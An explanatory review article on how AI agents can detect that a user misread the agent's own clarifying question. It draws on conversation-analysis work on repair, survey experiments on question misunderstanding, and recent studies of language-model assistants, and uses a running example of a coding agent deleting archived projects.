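# Detecting that a user has misunderstood the AI's own question

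## When an answer shows that the question was misread

AI systems that do work for people often ask a question before they act, such as which of two files to change or whether to send a message now or later. A system then treats the user's answer as what the user wants. This works only if the user understood the question as the system meant it. Otherwise the answer reflects the misreading, and the system can't directly observe how the user read the question. Detecting a misreading means telling such an answer apart from a sound one, preferably before the system does something it can't undo. The relevant research comes from the study of ordinary conversation, survey methodology, spoken dialogue systems and, more recently, language models.

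For example, a coding agent (an AI system that edits, runs and deletes files on a programmer's computer) might ask while tidying a disk, "Should I exclude the archived projects from the clean-up?" The agent means "leave out", so "yes" keeps the projects and "no" deletes them. The user wants to keep them but takes "exclude" to mean "clear out" and answers "No", so the agent deletes them.

The user gave the right answer to the question as they read it, and the agent correctly carried out the answer as it read it. The trouble is that two users with opposite wishes would both say "No":

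| How the user takes "exclude" | User wants to keep the projects | User wants them deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "leave out of the clean-up" (what the agent meant) | "Yes" | "No" |
| "clear out" | "No" | "Yes" |

The agent can't tell from the one-word answer whether the user understood the question and wants the projects deleted, or misread it and wants them kept. How far it should lean either way depends on how likely each reading and each wish was beforehand. If the user had typed "No, I still need them", the agent's reading would be bizarre, because the user would be ordering the projects deleted because they need them. The reply makes perfect sense on the other reading, so the four extra words would have revealed the misunderstanding and prevented the archive's deletion.

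### What counts as a misreading

A user misreads the system's question when they take it to mean something the system did not intend and answer accordingly. Answers can also go wrong for several other reasons, which call for different remedies.

The concept closest to misreading is non-understanding. *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes non-understanding from misunderstanding by what the hearer is aware of. In non-understanding, the hearer knows they have failed to reach a single complete interpretation, either because they found none or because they found several and can't choose. In misunderstanding, the hearer reaches an interpretation and believes it is complete and correct, but it is wrong. A user who misreads a question misunderstands it in this sense. If the user in the example had hesitated over "exclude"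 and typed "exclude as in keep?", that would have been non-understanding, and the agent could simply have explained what it meant.

A misconception is a false belief about the subject matter, held by someone who understood the question. *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference* (McRoy and Hirst, 1995) gives the example of believing that Canada is one of the United States. In the clean-up case, suppose a user reads "exclude" as the agent meant it but says "No" while wrongly believing that a backup of the archive exists. That user asked for the deletion and got it. Rewording the question would not help them, but telling them that there is no backup would. The distinction between a misconception and a misread question matters wherever a program asks people questions, and *Evidence of Misunderstandings in Tutorial Dialogue and their Impact on Learning* (Jordan, Litman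 and colleagues) applies it to students answering a computer tutor.

Other failures involve neither a wrong reading nor a wrong belief. In a slip, the user understands the question and means "yes" but types "no". An inattentive user may dismiss the question without forming any reading of it, though inattention can also cause a misreading. Another user may understand the question but not know whether anything in the archive still matters. A user may also change their mind after answering correctly, if they wanted the projects gone on Monday but miss them on Tuesday.

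A bare "No" may come from a user who read the question correctly and wants the projects deleted, or from one who misread it, made a slip, answered by reflex, held a false belief about backups, or guessed without knowing the answer. A user who later changes their mind has also answered "No", and their complaint ("I needed those!") sounds the same as that of a user who misread the question. Non-understanding is the most likely to show in the wording, because users who know they are lost can say so. Users who know they don't have the answer can say that too, though users in either group may prefer to guess.

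When a user gives a reason, the agent can rule out some explanations for the answer but still can't be sure which is right. "No, I still need them" rules out a deliberate choice to delete the projects, but it fits a slip of the finger as well as a misreading. The agent should keep the projects in either case, but the difference matters for its next question. A user who took "exclude" to mean "clear out" will probably do so again, while a slip is no evidence about the agent's choice of words.

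### Grounding

*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) argues that asking a question takes more than saying the words. The speaker presents an utterance, and the partner then has to accept it by giving evidence of having understood it. The question enters their common ground, meaning what the two take themselves to have established together, only after both steps. This process, which Clark and Schaefer call grounding, succeeds when both parties believe that the partner has understood the speaker "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

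Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate the point with a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she then answers "no". On their account, Alan did not manage to ask his question just by uttering it in full.

Barbara's query is a sign of trouble. More often people just answer, and the answer is then the asker's first evidence of how they understood the question. In an example from Clark and Schaefer, someone asks "how far is it from Huddersfield to Coventry" and is told about a hundred miles. By answering straight away, the respondent passes up the chance to ask for clarification and shows that she recognised a question. The content of her answer also shows part of what she took the question to be, since "a hundred miles" is the sort of thing one says about a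 distance. In another of their examples, a man asks "how much does Norman get off" and hears "only Friday and Monday". Clark and Schaefer observe that the reply "about six hundred pounds a month" would have shown a misunderstanding.

The strength of that evidence depends on the answer. The user's "No" to the coding agent shows that the user thought they had understood the agent's words and took them for a yes/no question. It reveals almost nothing about which yes/no question the user had in mind, because "No" can answer any of them. "A hundred miles" is better evidence because it can answer only a limited range of questions.

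This need not be a problem if a misunderstanding would do little harm. Clark and Schaefer's criterion requires only enough understanding for "current purposes", and they expect people to want stronger evidence when the purpose is more demanding. A person who gives out a telephone number may expect to hear it read back digit by digit. Similarly, a bare "No" may be enough evidence that a user understood a question about the colour of a chart, but not one about deleting an archive. Clark and Brennan also argue that speakers look for evidence that they have been understood, not just for signs of trouble. Otherwise, they write, "we would often accept information we had little justification for accepting". An agent makes this mistake if it assumes that any user who gives a grammatical answer has understood the question, and acts on the answer unless the user objects.

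Clark and Schaefer's account may not fully apply to typed exchanges with software, because they built it on recordings of casual British conversation. Speakers in the same room can use nods, smiles and eye contact, and speakers on the telephone can still interrupt at just the right moment. Clark and Schaefer note that people connected through computer terminals can't use timing in this way. The coding agent has even fewer cues than the speakers the theory describes, so it has to rely more on the wording of the answer.

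### Question, answer, correction

When an answer shows that a question was misread, the person who asked it can correct the misunderstanding. Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk, call this a third-position repair. In *Repair after Next Turn*, Schegloff (1992) places the misunderstood turn in first position, the reply that reveals the misunderstanding in second, and the original speaker's correction in third. In one of the recordings, a fire department dispatcher asks a caller for the house number, and the caller answers "No phone". After a short tangle ("Sir?" "No phone at all"), the dispatcher says "No I mean the uh house number", and the caller gives it. A third-position repair can come later than the third turn, as it does here, as long as it follows the reply that reveals the misunderstanding.

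In the clean-up case, the agent's question is in first position and "No, I still need them" is in second. In third position the agent could say, "By 'exclude' I meant leave them out of the clean-up, so I'll keep them." Schegloff finds that such repairs tend to have the same structure. The speaker rejects the wrong reading ("I don't mean X") and supplies the right one ("I mean Y"), though either part may be missing. This gives the hearer a second chance to answer. Clark and Schaefer give an example about house prices. Asked "who evaluates the property", a woman names the surveyor for the building society. The man who asked says no, he meant who decides the asking price, and she answers, "whatever people will pay". Both then drop the first answer. An agent should likewise treat a misread answer as a reply to a question it didn't ask. Changing the "No" to a "Yes" is safe only if the agent also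 knows which misreading occurred.

This condition is demanding. According to Schegloff, to make a third-position repair, the asker must understand the reply well enough to see both that it rests on a misunderstanding and what the misunderstanding is. People manage this regularly, which Schegloff attributes to misunderstandings being orderly, in that people take words to have meanings those words can have. Hirst and colleagues describe the same recognition as reasoning in which speakers notice that the reply would have been expected if their own earlier turn had meant something else. The agent can apply this test by going through the other meanings "exclude" could have and checking whether "No, I still need them" would be an ordinary reply to the question under any of them.

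When people can't find the alternative reading, the reply just baffles them. In Schegloff's example, a man with a suspended licence tells a radio host that he works in a driving school. The host takes him for an instructor and asks what he does there if he can't drive. The caller doesn't see why the host is asking and says "Excuse me?" Only several turns later does he explain that he just runs errands to the motor vehicle office. Such bafflement is still useful to a system, because a reply that makes no sense is a reason to ask again, even if the cause is unclear.

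A misreading can also be caught later, in what Schegloff calls fourth-position repair, when the person who misunderstood finds out from what the other does next. A visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk, apparently thinking that he wants to look up a date. When he asks if she has one that hangs on the wall, she says, "Oh, you want one". If the coding agent had replied "All right, deleting the archived projects", the user might have caught the misreading in the same way. Conversation usually allows time for this repair because the next move is more talk, but an agent's next move may be to delete the projects.

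Much of the repair that people already do with software corrects the software's misreading of the user. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of how students use ChatGPT, has a category for messages in which the student corrects the chatbot's misreading of a prompt, such as "no i mean without using boolean". The student spoke first, the chatbot's response revealed the misreading, and the student made the third-position repair. When the user misreads the system's question, the roles are reversed, and the system has to detect the misreading from the user's answer.

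### Why a misreading is harder to catch than a non-understanding

Designers of spoken dialogue systems ran into this asymmetry early. Danieli, in *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication*, describes DIALOGOS, a telephone system for Italian railway timetables. When line noise left the program with no interpretation, it detected the failure immediately and asked the caller to repeat. When it misrecognized "Roma" as "Arona", it had a valid station name and carried on. These calls recovered because the caller heard the wrong city read back and objected. In the clean-up example, the user can't correct the error this way, because the user is the one who has misunderstood and doesn't know it.

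So neither side has a reason to speak up. The user found a sensible meaning, and the agent got a relevant answer of the right form. McRoy and Hirst write that participants normally presume understanding if they detect nothing unusual. In one of their examples, a man who is asked "Where do you do this?" replies "To make the crops grow", which is immediately odd because he gives a reason when asked for a place. But "no" is an expected answer to the yes/no question the agent meant to ask, even if the user read it differently, so the reasoning that Hirst and colleagues describe never starts.

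People can notice signs of trouble in a conversation and still misjudge the cause. Schegloff reports a call to a radio programme during the Vietnam war in which the host and caller say "there" for both Vietnam and Korea, until each loses track of which country the other means. The caller, meaning Korea, insists that American troops are there for the United Nations. The host thinks he means Vietnam and tells him that he has been reading bad newspapers. They end up close to shouting. Both had plenty of evidence that something was wrong, but each took the problem to be a factual error by the other rather than a misunderstanding. They found out only because the caller looked it up in an almanac and rang back.

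The opposite error is also possible. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) takes up Lucy Suchman's 1987 idea of the false alarm, in which a system identifies trouble where none exists. An agent that questioned every "No" would raise many false alarms.

Schegloff warns that the absence of repair doesn't guarantee that the reply reflected an acceptable understanding, since people sometimes notice misunderstandings and let them pass. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, makes a related point about long working sessions with language models, in which a model sometimes restates what the user said with the meaning changed. Bensen argues that ordinary repair is difficult there because nothing in the record looks revised. The evidence is thin, since it rests on two main cases from Bensen's own sessions,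 and in both the model made the error, not the user. But the clean-up transcript also shows no sign of a problem. It contains a clear question and a clear answer, and anyone who read it afterwards would conclude that the user had approved the deletion.

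## How often people misread questions, and which questions they misread

A misreading may leave no trace in a transcript, so a researcher who wants to count misreadings also needs to know how people would have answered if they had understood the question. There are two main ways to do this. One is to ask people about material the researcher provides, so that the right answers are known in advance. The other is to ask people about their own lives, explain what the question meant, and ask again.

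### Wrong answers in a product search

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, used the first method. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant picked a familiar product category, and the system assigned them a random product from it. Participants read the product's title and description and looked at a picture. The description then disappeared, and the system tried to find the product by asking whether some term, say "cotton", was "relevant to the product you are looking for". Participants could answer "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure". After each answer they saw pictures of the system's sixteen top-ranked products, and they could stop at any time.

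For 53 participants, the system updated its ranking with the answers that matched the description, whatever the participants said. For another 48, it used the participants' own answers.

| | System used the correct answers | System used the participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Conversations | 1,025 | 1,833 |
| Correct answers | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| "Not sure" | 9.6% | 9.5% |
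| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Questions per product, mean (median) | 11.4 (7) | 21 (14) |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Thought the system helpful | 83.9% | 66% |

Relying on the participants' own answers nearly doubled the number of questions and halved the share of people who stopped because they had found the product, even though the second group made fewer mistakes than the first. At an error rate of 12.2%, a search of 21 questions contains two or three wrong answers on average. A wrong answer can push the right product down the list and lead the system to ask about the wrong things next. The two groups were made up of different people, which may explain part of the difference, but Zou and colleagues also think the wrong answers interfered with the algorithm.

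Error rates varied between participants and somewhat less between products, but they varied far more between questions, and a small set of questions got wrong answers almost every time. Zou and colleagues suggest that some questions were more ambiguous than others, though they did not work out what the frequently missed questions had in common. Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern well, because careless people should make mistakes on all sorts of questions, and the researchers had already dropped participants whose answers looked random.

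One possible cause is the word "relevant". The system counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the product's description. If the description of a bath towel never mentioned bathrooms, a shopper who naturally said that "bathroom" was relevant would be marked wrong. The question's wording would be at fault for this misreading.

The figures of 17.3% and 12.2% include all wrong answers, not just those caused by misreading. Participants could no longer see the description, so some may have understood the question but forgotten the answer. Others may have guessed or clicked the wrong button. The error rate stayed roughly level as the conversations went on, which is evidence against steadily fading memory, but people could also have missed a detail when they first read the description. The figures are therefore an upper bound on the rate of misreadings that changed an answer. The total rate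 of misreading could be higher, since someone can misunderstand a yes/no question and still answer it correctly.

Zou, Chen and Kanoulas (2020), in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems*, ran a smaller study with a very similar set-up and found a much lower error rate. In 489 conversations about 33 products, 21 crowd workers answered correctly 95% of the time, were unsure 3.5% of the time and were wrong 1.5% of the time. When the system used workers' own answers in the larger study, as it did here, the error rate was 12.2%, about eight times as high.

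Several things might explain the gap. Before the questions began, workers in the smaller study saw the product's title, description and picture, along with terms the program had extracted from its reviews. The program drew its questions from terms like these, so a worker asked about cotton might only have had to recognise a word from the list. The list would also have suggested what the system counted as belonging to the product, so it could have prevented misreadings as well as forgetting. The smaller study's wording, "Are you seeking for a cotton item?", is clumsy, but it leaves less room for interpretation than asking whether cotton is "relevant". And if most errors come from a few bad questions, a study with only 33 products may not have included them.

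Neither study varied these things one at a time, so we can't tell from the gap how many of the errors were misreadings. The error rate clearly depends on the details of the task, though, so neither 1.5% nor 17.3% is a safe estimate for the users of another question-asking system.

### Asking again with an explanation

Survey researchers have better evidence on misreading, because they have asked respondents what they counted when answering. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) had professional interviewers phone 227 people from a national sample of American households twice, about a week apart. The interviewers used ten questions from government surveys. Five asked for numbers, such as how many people lived in the home, and five asked whether the household had bought certain things, such as furniture.

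In the first interview, the interviewers read each question exactly as written and refused to explain it. If someone asked what a word meant, they said things like "Whatever it means to you". The second interview followed the same rules for 118 people. For the other 109, the interviewer could explain in their own words what the question was meant to cover, whether or not the person asked.

Without explanations, 11.0% of answers changed between the two interviews, which is normal for surveys of this kind and probably reflects lapses of memory and reporting errors. With explanations, 21.8% changed. For example, one respondent said in the first interview that five people lived in the home, and mentioned a sister at college. When the second interviewer explained that people away at school didn't count, the respondent answered, "Okay then four".

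People change their answers for many reasons, so Conrad and Schober also had anyone who reported a purchase list what they had bought. In the first interview, only 57% of the listed purchases fitted the survey's official definitions. In the second, the figure was again 57% if the interviewer explained nothing, but 95% if the interviewer could explain. This makes it hard to attribute the extra changes to a different interview style or to people trying to please a chattier interviewer. When people in the explained interviews dropped a purchase they had reported earlier, it usually hadn't fitted the definitions.

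The difference between 21.8% and 11.0% suggests that misreading affected roughly one answer in nine. This estimate is rough because Conrad and Schober had no independent records to check the answers against. They also couldn't know the right answers in advance, unlike Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), who used fictional scenarios. Nor could they use the list of purchases to identify people who wrongly said "no" both times. Still, the questions were about ordinary things like bedrooms and furniture, and the government agencies had tested all of them beforehand.

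The survey's question about "moving" expenses covered only fees paid to professional movers, but people also included the cost of their own travel or of moving their things themselves in a hired truck. These two mistakes made up 130 of the 139 problems that Conrad and Schober counted for this question, and a few extra words could have prevented most of them. The problems with furniture were more varied, involving 23 of the 26 parts of the official definition. Some of these may have been lapses of memory, since the count included items that a person listed in only one of the two interviews. But if people do misread a question in twenty different ways, no rewording of reasonable length will prevent all of the misreadings.

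### Misreadings that don't change the answer

Schober et al. (2018), in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, looked at 131 interviews about tobacco use. After the interview, respondents answered questions about how they had interpreted the survey's terms, then retook the survey with standard definitions in front of them. When asked whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their entire life, 12% changed their answer once they had the definition.

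*Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, by Conrad and Schober, reports that people interpreted even a very plain question about cigarette smoking differently. Some counted marijuana, pipes or cigars as well as cigarettes. Some left out cigarettes that they had only taken a puff from or hadn't bought themselves. The question matters more than most because it sorts people into smokers and non-smokers for the rest of the survey. In this earlier account of the research, which covers 125 respondents, differing interpretations put 10% of people in the wrong group.

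The same account reports that people's understanding differed from the researchers' on at least one point 59% of the time. When it did, they changed their answer after seeing the definition only 45% of the time. Together, these figures suggest that people both interpreted something differently and changed their answer about a quarter of the time. Even this may overstate the harm from misreading, because people sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to meaning.

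More than half of the differing interpretations therefore made no difference to the answer. Someone who has never smoked anything will say "no" to the question about 100 cigarettes, whatever they think a cigarette is. A different interpretation changes the answer only if it differs on a point that matters in that person's case. This is reassuring if a system asks one question and then acts, but less so if it keeps using the same word, because a difference that was harmless in the first question may affect the answer to a later one.

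People rarely noticed that they had misunderstood a question. Conrad and Schober's *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification*, another report on the smoking research, found that respondents misunderstood key terms 49% of the time on average. Respondents almost never asked what words like "smoking" meant, and interviewers almost never offered to explain.

### What people misread

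Schaeffer and Presser, reviewing research on survey questions, describe work by Belson in 1981 in which respondents stretched or narrowed the concepts in a question. That covers many of the cases above, but not the archive that the coding agent deleted, where the user got the direction of the question wrong. At least six things can go wrong, and each of them could easily happen with an agent:

| What the user misreads | An agent's question | How the readings differ |
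|---|---|---|
| The boundary of an everyday word | "Can I delete the temporary files?" | The agent means files that programs created; the user also thinks of old drafts |
| Which object is meant | "Is the old database still in use?" | The agent means last year's database; the user thinks of the backup |
| Polarity (what "yes" stands for) | "Should I exclude the archived projects?" | The agent means "leave out"; the user thinks of "clear out" |
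| The kind of answer wanted | "When does the program crash?" | The agent wants a time of day; the user describes what sets it off |
| The scope of the question | "May I overwrite existing files?" | The agent means from now on; the user means this once |
| Options that don't fit | "Keep your version or the server's?" | The user wants parts of both and picks "mine", expecting the agent to merge the rest |

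The survey evidence is strongest for everyday words. In the household survey, people reported their phone bills as spending on "telephone or telephone accessories", and beer and wine as "whiskey or other liquors". Conrad and Schober's laboratory studies used a floor lamp, which may or may not count as furniture. Words like these are risky because they seem too simple to ask about. Sometimes people also don't think of the thing the question is meant to cover. Kudela (2010), which tested questions about tobacco, describes a woman who had quit cigarettes five years earlier but still smoked a hookah. She didn't think of it when asked about a "pipe filled with tobacco", and went back to it only after the interview had moved on.

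Defining a word doesn't help if two people agree on what it means but have different things in mind, as the radio host and his caller did with "there". People giving directions from maps that don't quite match have the same problem.

Polarity errors are worse than most because they reverse the answer. A user who misreads "exclude" asks for the opposite of what they want, whereas wrongly counting a floor lamp as furniture makes an answer only slightly wrong. Negatives make polarity errors more likely, as pollsters found when a double negative in an American poll about the Holocaust produced alarming and misleading results.

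People can give a different kind of answer from the one the asker wanted without anyone noticing. Conrad and Schober describe a woman who is asked how many restaurant meals she bought last month. She could count them one by one, estimate from how often she usually eats out, or give a general impression. Each method may produce a different number, and none of the numbers would look odd.

People may also misread the scope of a question. Dogslife, an online study of dogs, asked owners on its registration form, "Does anybody in the household smoke?" The researchers also visited some of the owners at home. Of 37 households that had registered as non-smoking, four turned out to have smokers, who explained that they only smoked outside. *Validity of Internet-Based Longitudinal Study Data* suggests that they may have taken the question to be about smoking inside the house. This is plausible, but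 the owners may also have preferred not to mention their smoking.

An earlier question can also change the scope of the next one. Schaeffer and Presser point out that people expect each turn in a conversation to ask for something new. Someone who has just rated their marriage may leave it out when asked about their life as a whole. Similarly, if an agent asks about a user's photos and then about "all your files", the user could take the second question to exclude the photos.

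A list of options can leave out the user's case. *Exploring the Use of Little Cigars by Students* warns that some young smokers regard little cigars as neither cigarettes nor cigars. If a survey asks only about cigarettes and cigars, these smokers can answer "no" to both, truthfully by their own definitions, and the survey will undercount tobacco use. A user answering an agent may instead pick the nearest option and assume that the agent will understand what it leaves out.

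These causes overlap, and it isn't always possible to tell which one led to a misreading. The Dogslife owners may have misjudged the scope of the question or the boundary of the word "household". There is also no count comparing all six causes. Conrad and Schober's figures are mostly about the boundaries of words, because official definitions settle those, so they can't show how common polarity errors are.

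### Language-model assistants

None of the recent studies of language-model assistants examined here isolates misreading, although several come close.

The closest study is *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or choosing a flat. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions per decision, for example whether they would rather install a smart lock themselves or have someone else do it. Each question had two options, neither of them correct, because the researchers wanted people to express a preference. If a participant misread a question and picked the option they didn't want, the data would just show a different preference.

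In the experiment, people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the assistant's response and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke one of their stated requirements. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. If the same holds after a misread question, users will be least careful in checking the part of the response that contains the resulting mistake.

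Tests with simulated users mostly place the misunderstanding in the user's request or in the assistant, rather than in how the user reads the assistant's question. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which the user's request may leave out a requirement, rest on a false assumption or contain a wrong value. Its list of eleven such faults comes from an earlier benchmark, Drift-Bench, and all eleven lie in the request. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user is told in its prompt that it asked an ambiguous question and knows "exactly what you meant". It can correct an assistant that has misunderstood it, but the set-up does not have it misread anything itself.

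*SWE-chat* (2026) collects real work sessions between programmers and coding agents, including some in which the agent stops to ask a question with a list of options. It sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections and reports that something failed. Any of these could result from a misread question, but the labels don't show which ones did.

For now, the survey figures are the best available guide, but they could overstate or understate how often people misread an AI agent's questions. Conrad and Schober note that survey respondents have little reason to question their own interpretation, because a mistake has no consequences for them. A programmer whose files are at risk has more reason to be careful. But government agencies tested their questions before using them, while an agent often writes a question on the spot for a single user.

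## What goes wrong when a misreading is not noticed

The user who answered "No" to the clean-up question may have no reason to open the archive for another month. The agent has deleted the projects and reported that the clean-up is finished, but the user thinks the projects are safe. The harm from the misreading depends partly on what else the agent does because of that "No" before anyone checks.

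### How one wrong answer spreads

The most obvious harm comes from the action itself. The user can restore the projects in a minute if the agent moved them to a recycle bin, but may never get them back if it erased them.

The deletion also affects what the agent asks next. It might ask, "Should I stop the nightly backup of the archive folder, now that it's empty?" This could reveal the mistake, because the user will want to know why the folder is empty. But a later question can rely on the same mistake without exposing it. If the agent asks "Should I exclude the old photos?", the user may say "No" again, this time to protect the photos. The agent then has two answers that seem to support each other, but the user has made the same mistake twice.

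An agent that remembers things between sessions can carry the mistake into later ones. It might save a note that the user doesn't need archived projects, and next time delete them without asking. Anyone who suspects a misunderstanding can find the cause in the transcript, which still contains the word "exclude", but not in the note, which records only the agent's conclusion as if it were certain. The user would see at once that the note was wrong, but only if they read it.

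If the user complains, the company that runs the agent can point to the transcript, where the user appears to approve the deletion. The user probably won't remember the exact wording and may decide that they made a mistake or changed their mind.

Researchers have observed only parts of this chain. Wrong answers appear to have set back the product searches described earlier. In tests with simulated users, agents failed tasks because they followed a bad answer. A polling company once published misread answers as real opinions, and the correction took more than a year. These studies didn't follow a mistake from one session into the next, so the step from a misread answer to a stored preference is an inference. Applying the results of the software studies to misreadings is also an inference, because those studies didn't separate misreadings from other wrong answers.

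### Agents that follow a bad answer

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as booking a place to stay or comparing products. A language model played the user. It had the full instruction for the task, but it made the request in the words of a particular character, such as a student or a retired person on a modest income, and then answered the agent's questions. The agent saw only the conversation. Each of the 74 tasks was requested by four characters and also given once in its original wording. Nine models were tested as the agent.

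The agents asked 609 questions in all, and 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the other runs, where 1 means the agent met every requirement.

Agents asked more often when the task was hard, so the comparison can't show that a bad answer halves an agent's chances. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked in 31% of cases where the original wording also led to failure and in 26% of cases where it led to success. Harder tasks may also have drawn more questions per run, and each question is another chance for a conflicting answer. The average for all the characters' requests was 0.44, so runs in which the agent asked something tended to go badly even if none of the answers conflicted with the task.

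A second test comes closer to showing cause and effect. Li and colleagues reran the tasks with one model, GPT-6 Astra, and required it to ask at least one question before acting. In their original wording, the 36 action tasks were already complete, so the agent didn't need to ask anything. Its completion rate on these tasks fell from 58% to 47%, with five runs going from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. In all five, the simulated user answered with a constraint that wasn't in the instruction, such as a year that didn't match the website's data or a request to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent followed the constraint and never submitted anything. Five runs are few, and chance could account for some of the change, but these failures can be traced to the simulated user's answers.

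A conflicting answer doesn't always come from a misreading, though. In a failure that Li and colleagues call typical, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four characters said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original wording, the agent passed without asking. The simulated users seem to have understood the question and made up a year.

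So the 9% doesn't estimate how often users misread questions, and the true rate could be higher, because a misreading can produce an answer that doesn't contradict the instruction. In 78% of their answers, the simulated users added details that the task didn't mention, and some of those details could have come from misreadings that no one could detect. The results are more useful for showing what happened after the answer. An agent that accepts "2025" without checking it against the website would probably also accept a "No" that came from a misreading.

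The simulated users also missed many of the failures. After each run, they saw the agent's closing message and the browser tabs it had left open, and said whether the task was done. They judged 56% of 800 failed runs on action tasks to be done. When they could see what had changed on the website, that share fell to 27%.

Some of the 56% were not mistakes, because the user had asked only for a draft and got one. Li and colleagues looked separately at 205 failures that did not include such cases, and the figures were 46% and 27%. A language model made these judgements, and people might be misled less often. Still, the difference suggests that a closing message is a poor way to discover a mistake. In the clean-up case, "Clean-up finished" would not show the user the problem, but a list of the deleted folders would.

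### People check less after answering questions

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows how closely real people check. Half of the participants answered clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's response. Each participant worked through three decisions from a set of six, and each decision had a list of firm requirements that stayed on the screen. One requirement for the smart lock was installation within a week. The response had three paragraphs, each about one part of the decision, and the questions covered two of those parts.

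One of the three responses met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. The faulty responses still respected any preferences the participant had expressed. For example, someone who had chosen to install the lock themselves could get a self-installation plan in which the lock took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time reading the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
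| Mean time deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

After allowing for differences between participants and between decisions, Zheng and colleagues estimate that people who had answered questions spent 23% less time reading and 27% less time on the evaluation. The difference in how often people named the fault could be due to chance. Participants' general trust in the assistant didn't clearly change either, so they seem to have relaxed about this response without thinking better of the assistant overall.

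Acceptance rose by about as much for correct responses (15 percentage points) as for faulty ones (13). The questions apparently made people more willing to accept both good and bad responses, without making them worse at telling the two apart. This saves time when the response is right, but it also means people accept more faulty responses.

Among participants who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty response when the fault was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Among those who had answered no questions, 39% accepted a faulty response, so nearly all the extra acceptance came from the parts the assistant had asked about. Participants named the fault 23% of the time when a question had covered that part and 37% of the time when it had not.

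If these results carry over to misread questions, the exchange that causes the error also makes the user less likely to notice it. But Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. Their assistant always followed the preference the participant had chosen, and they warn that people may react differently to a response that contradicts it. After a misreading, the response matches the user's answer but not what the user wants.

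Whether the effect carries over to users who misread the question depends on its cause, and the experiment leaves two main explanations open. One is that answering a question and seeing the answer reflected in the response makes the matter feel settled. Users who misread the question would then check less too, because they have been through the same exchange. The other is that people skim a response because it visibly suits them. A misreading could then make them check more, since someone who wanted a professional to install the lock would probably notice instructions for doing it themselves.

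The clean-up user might not discover the misreading. If the agent reports "As you asked, I did not exclude the archived projects", a user who takes "exclude" to mean "clear out" will find that reassuring. The user is more likely to notice the mistake if the agent describes the outcome in words they won't misread in the same way.

Participants who had answered questions were also less likely to ask for a change based on personal preference. Such requests fell from 19% of responses to 11%. In the experiment this was mostly a good sign, because the assistant had already asked what they preferred. After a misreading, though, the user needs to make a request like "I'd rather have someone install it."

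People don't always fix a problem they notice. At the end, Zheng and colleagues explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had still accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, and those who said they had only suspected a problem had accepted it 90% of the time. Participants may have remembered being more suspicious than they were, but a vague suspicion evidently wasn't enough to make most of them object.

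The participants also didn't have to live with their decisions. A programmer whose work is at stake might read more carefully, although 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often check details themselves when they use AI.

### A misread question that became a statistic

In November 1992 the Roper Organization surveyed 992 American adults about the Holocaust for the American Jewish Committee. It asked them whether it seemed possible or impossible "that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened". The Committee reported in April 1993 that 22% had said "possible" and another 12% didn't know. It looked as though a third of Americans were open to Holocaust denial.

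An Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1994) describes a survey question in which people had to say it was impossible that the Holocaust never happened in order to affirm that it did. Anyone who lost track of one of the negatives could easily give the opposite of the answer they meant. Fifteen earlier questions had made clear what the Holocaust was, so the problem wasn't simply that people didn't know the subject of the question.

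Two polls in 1994 tested this. In January, Gallup put Roper's question to half of its respondents and a plainer one to the other half. In March, Roper repeated its survey with a new question. According to a letter by the historian Hagopian in the American Historical Association's magazine, it asked people whether it seemed possible that the extermination never happened or whether they felt "certain that it happened".

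| Poll | What people had to choose between | Expressed doubt | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roper, November 1992 | "Possible" or "impossible" that it never happened | 22% | 12% |
| Gallup, January 1994, one half | The same as Roper's | 33% | Not given |
| Gallup, January 1994, other half | Doubting that it happened, or not | 9% | 4% |
| Roper, March 1994 | Possible that it never happened, or certain that it happened | 1.1% | 8% |

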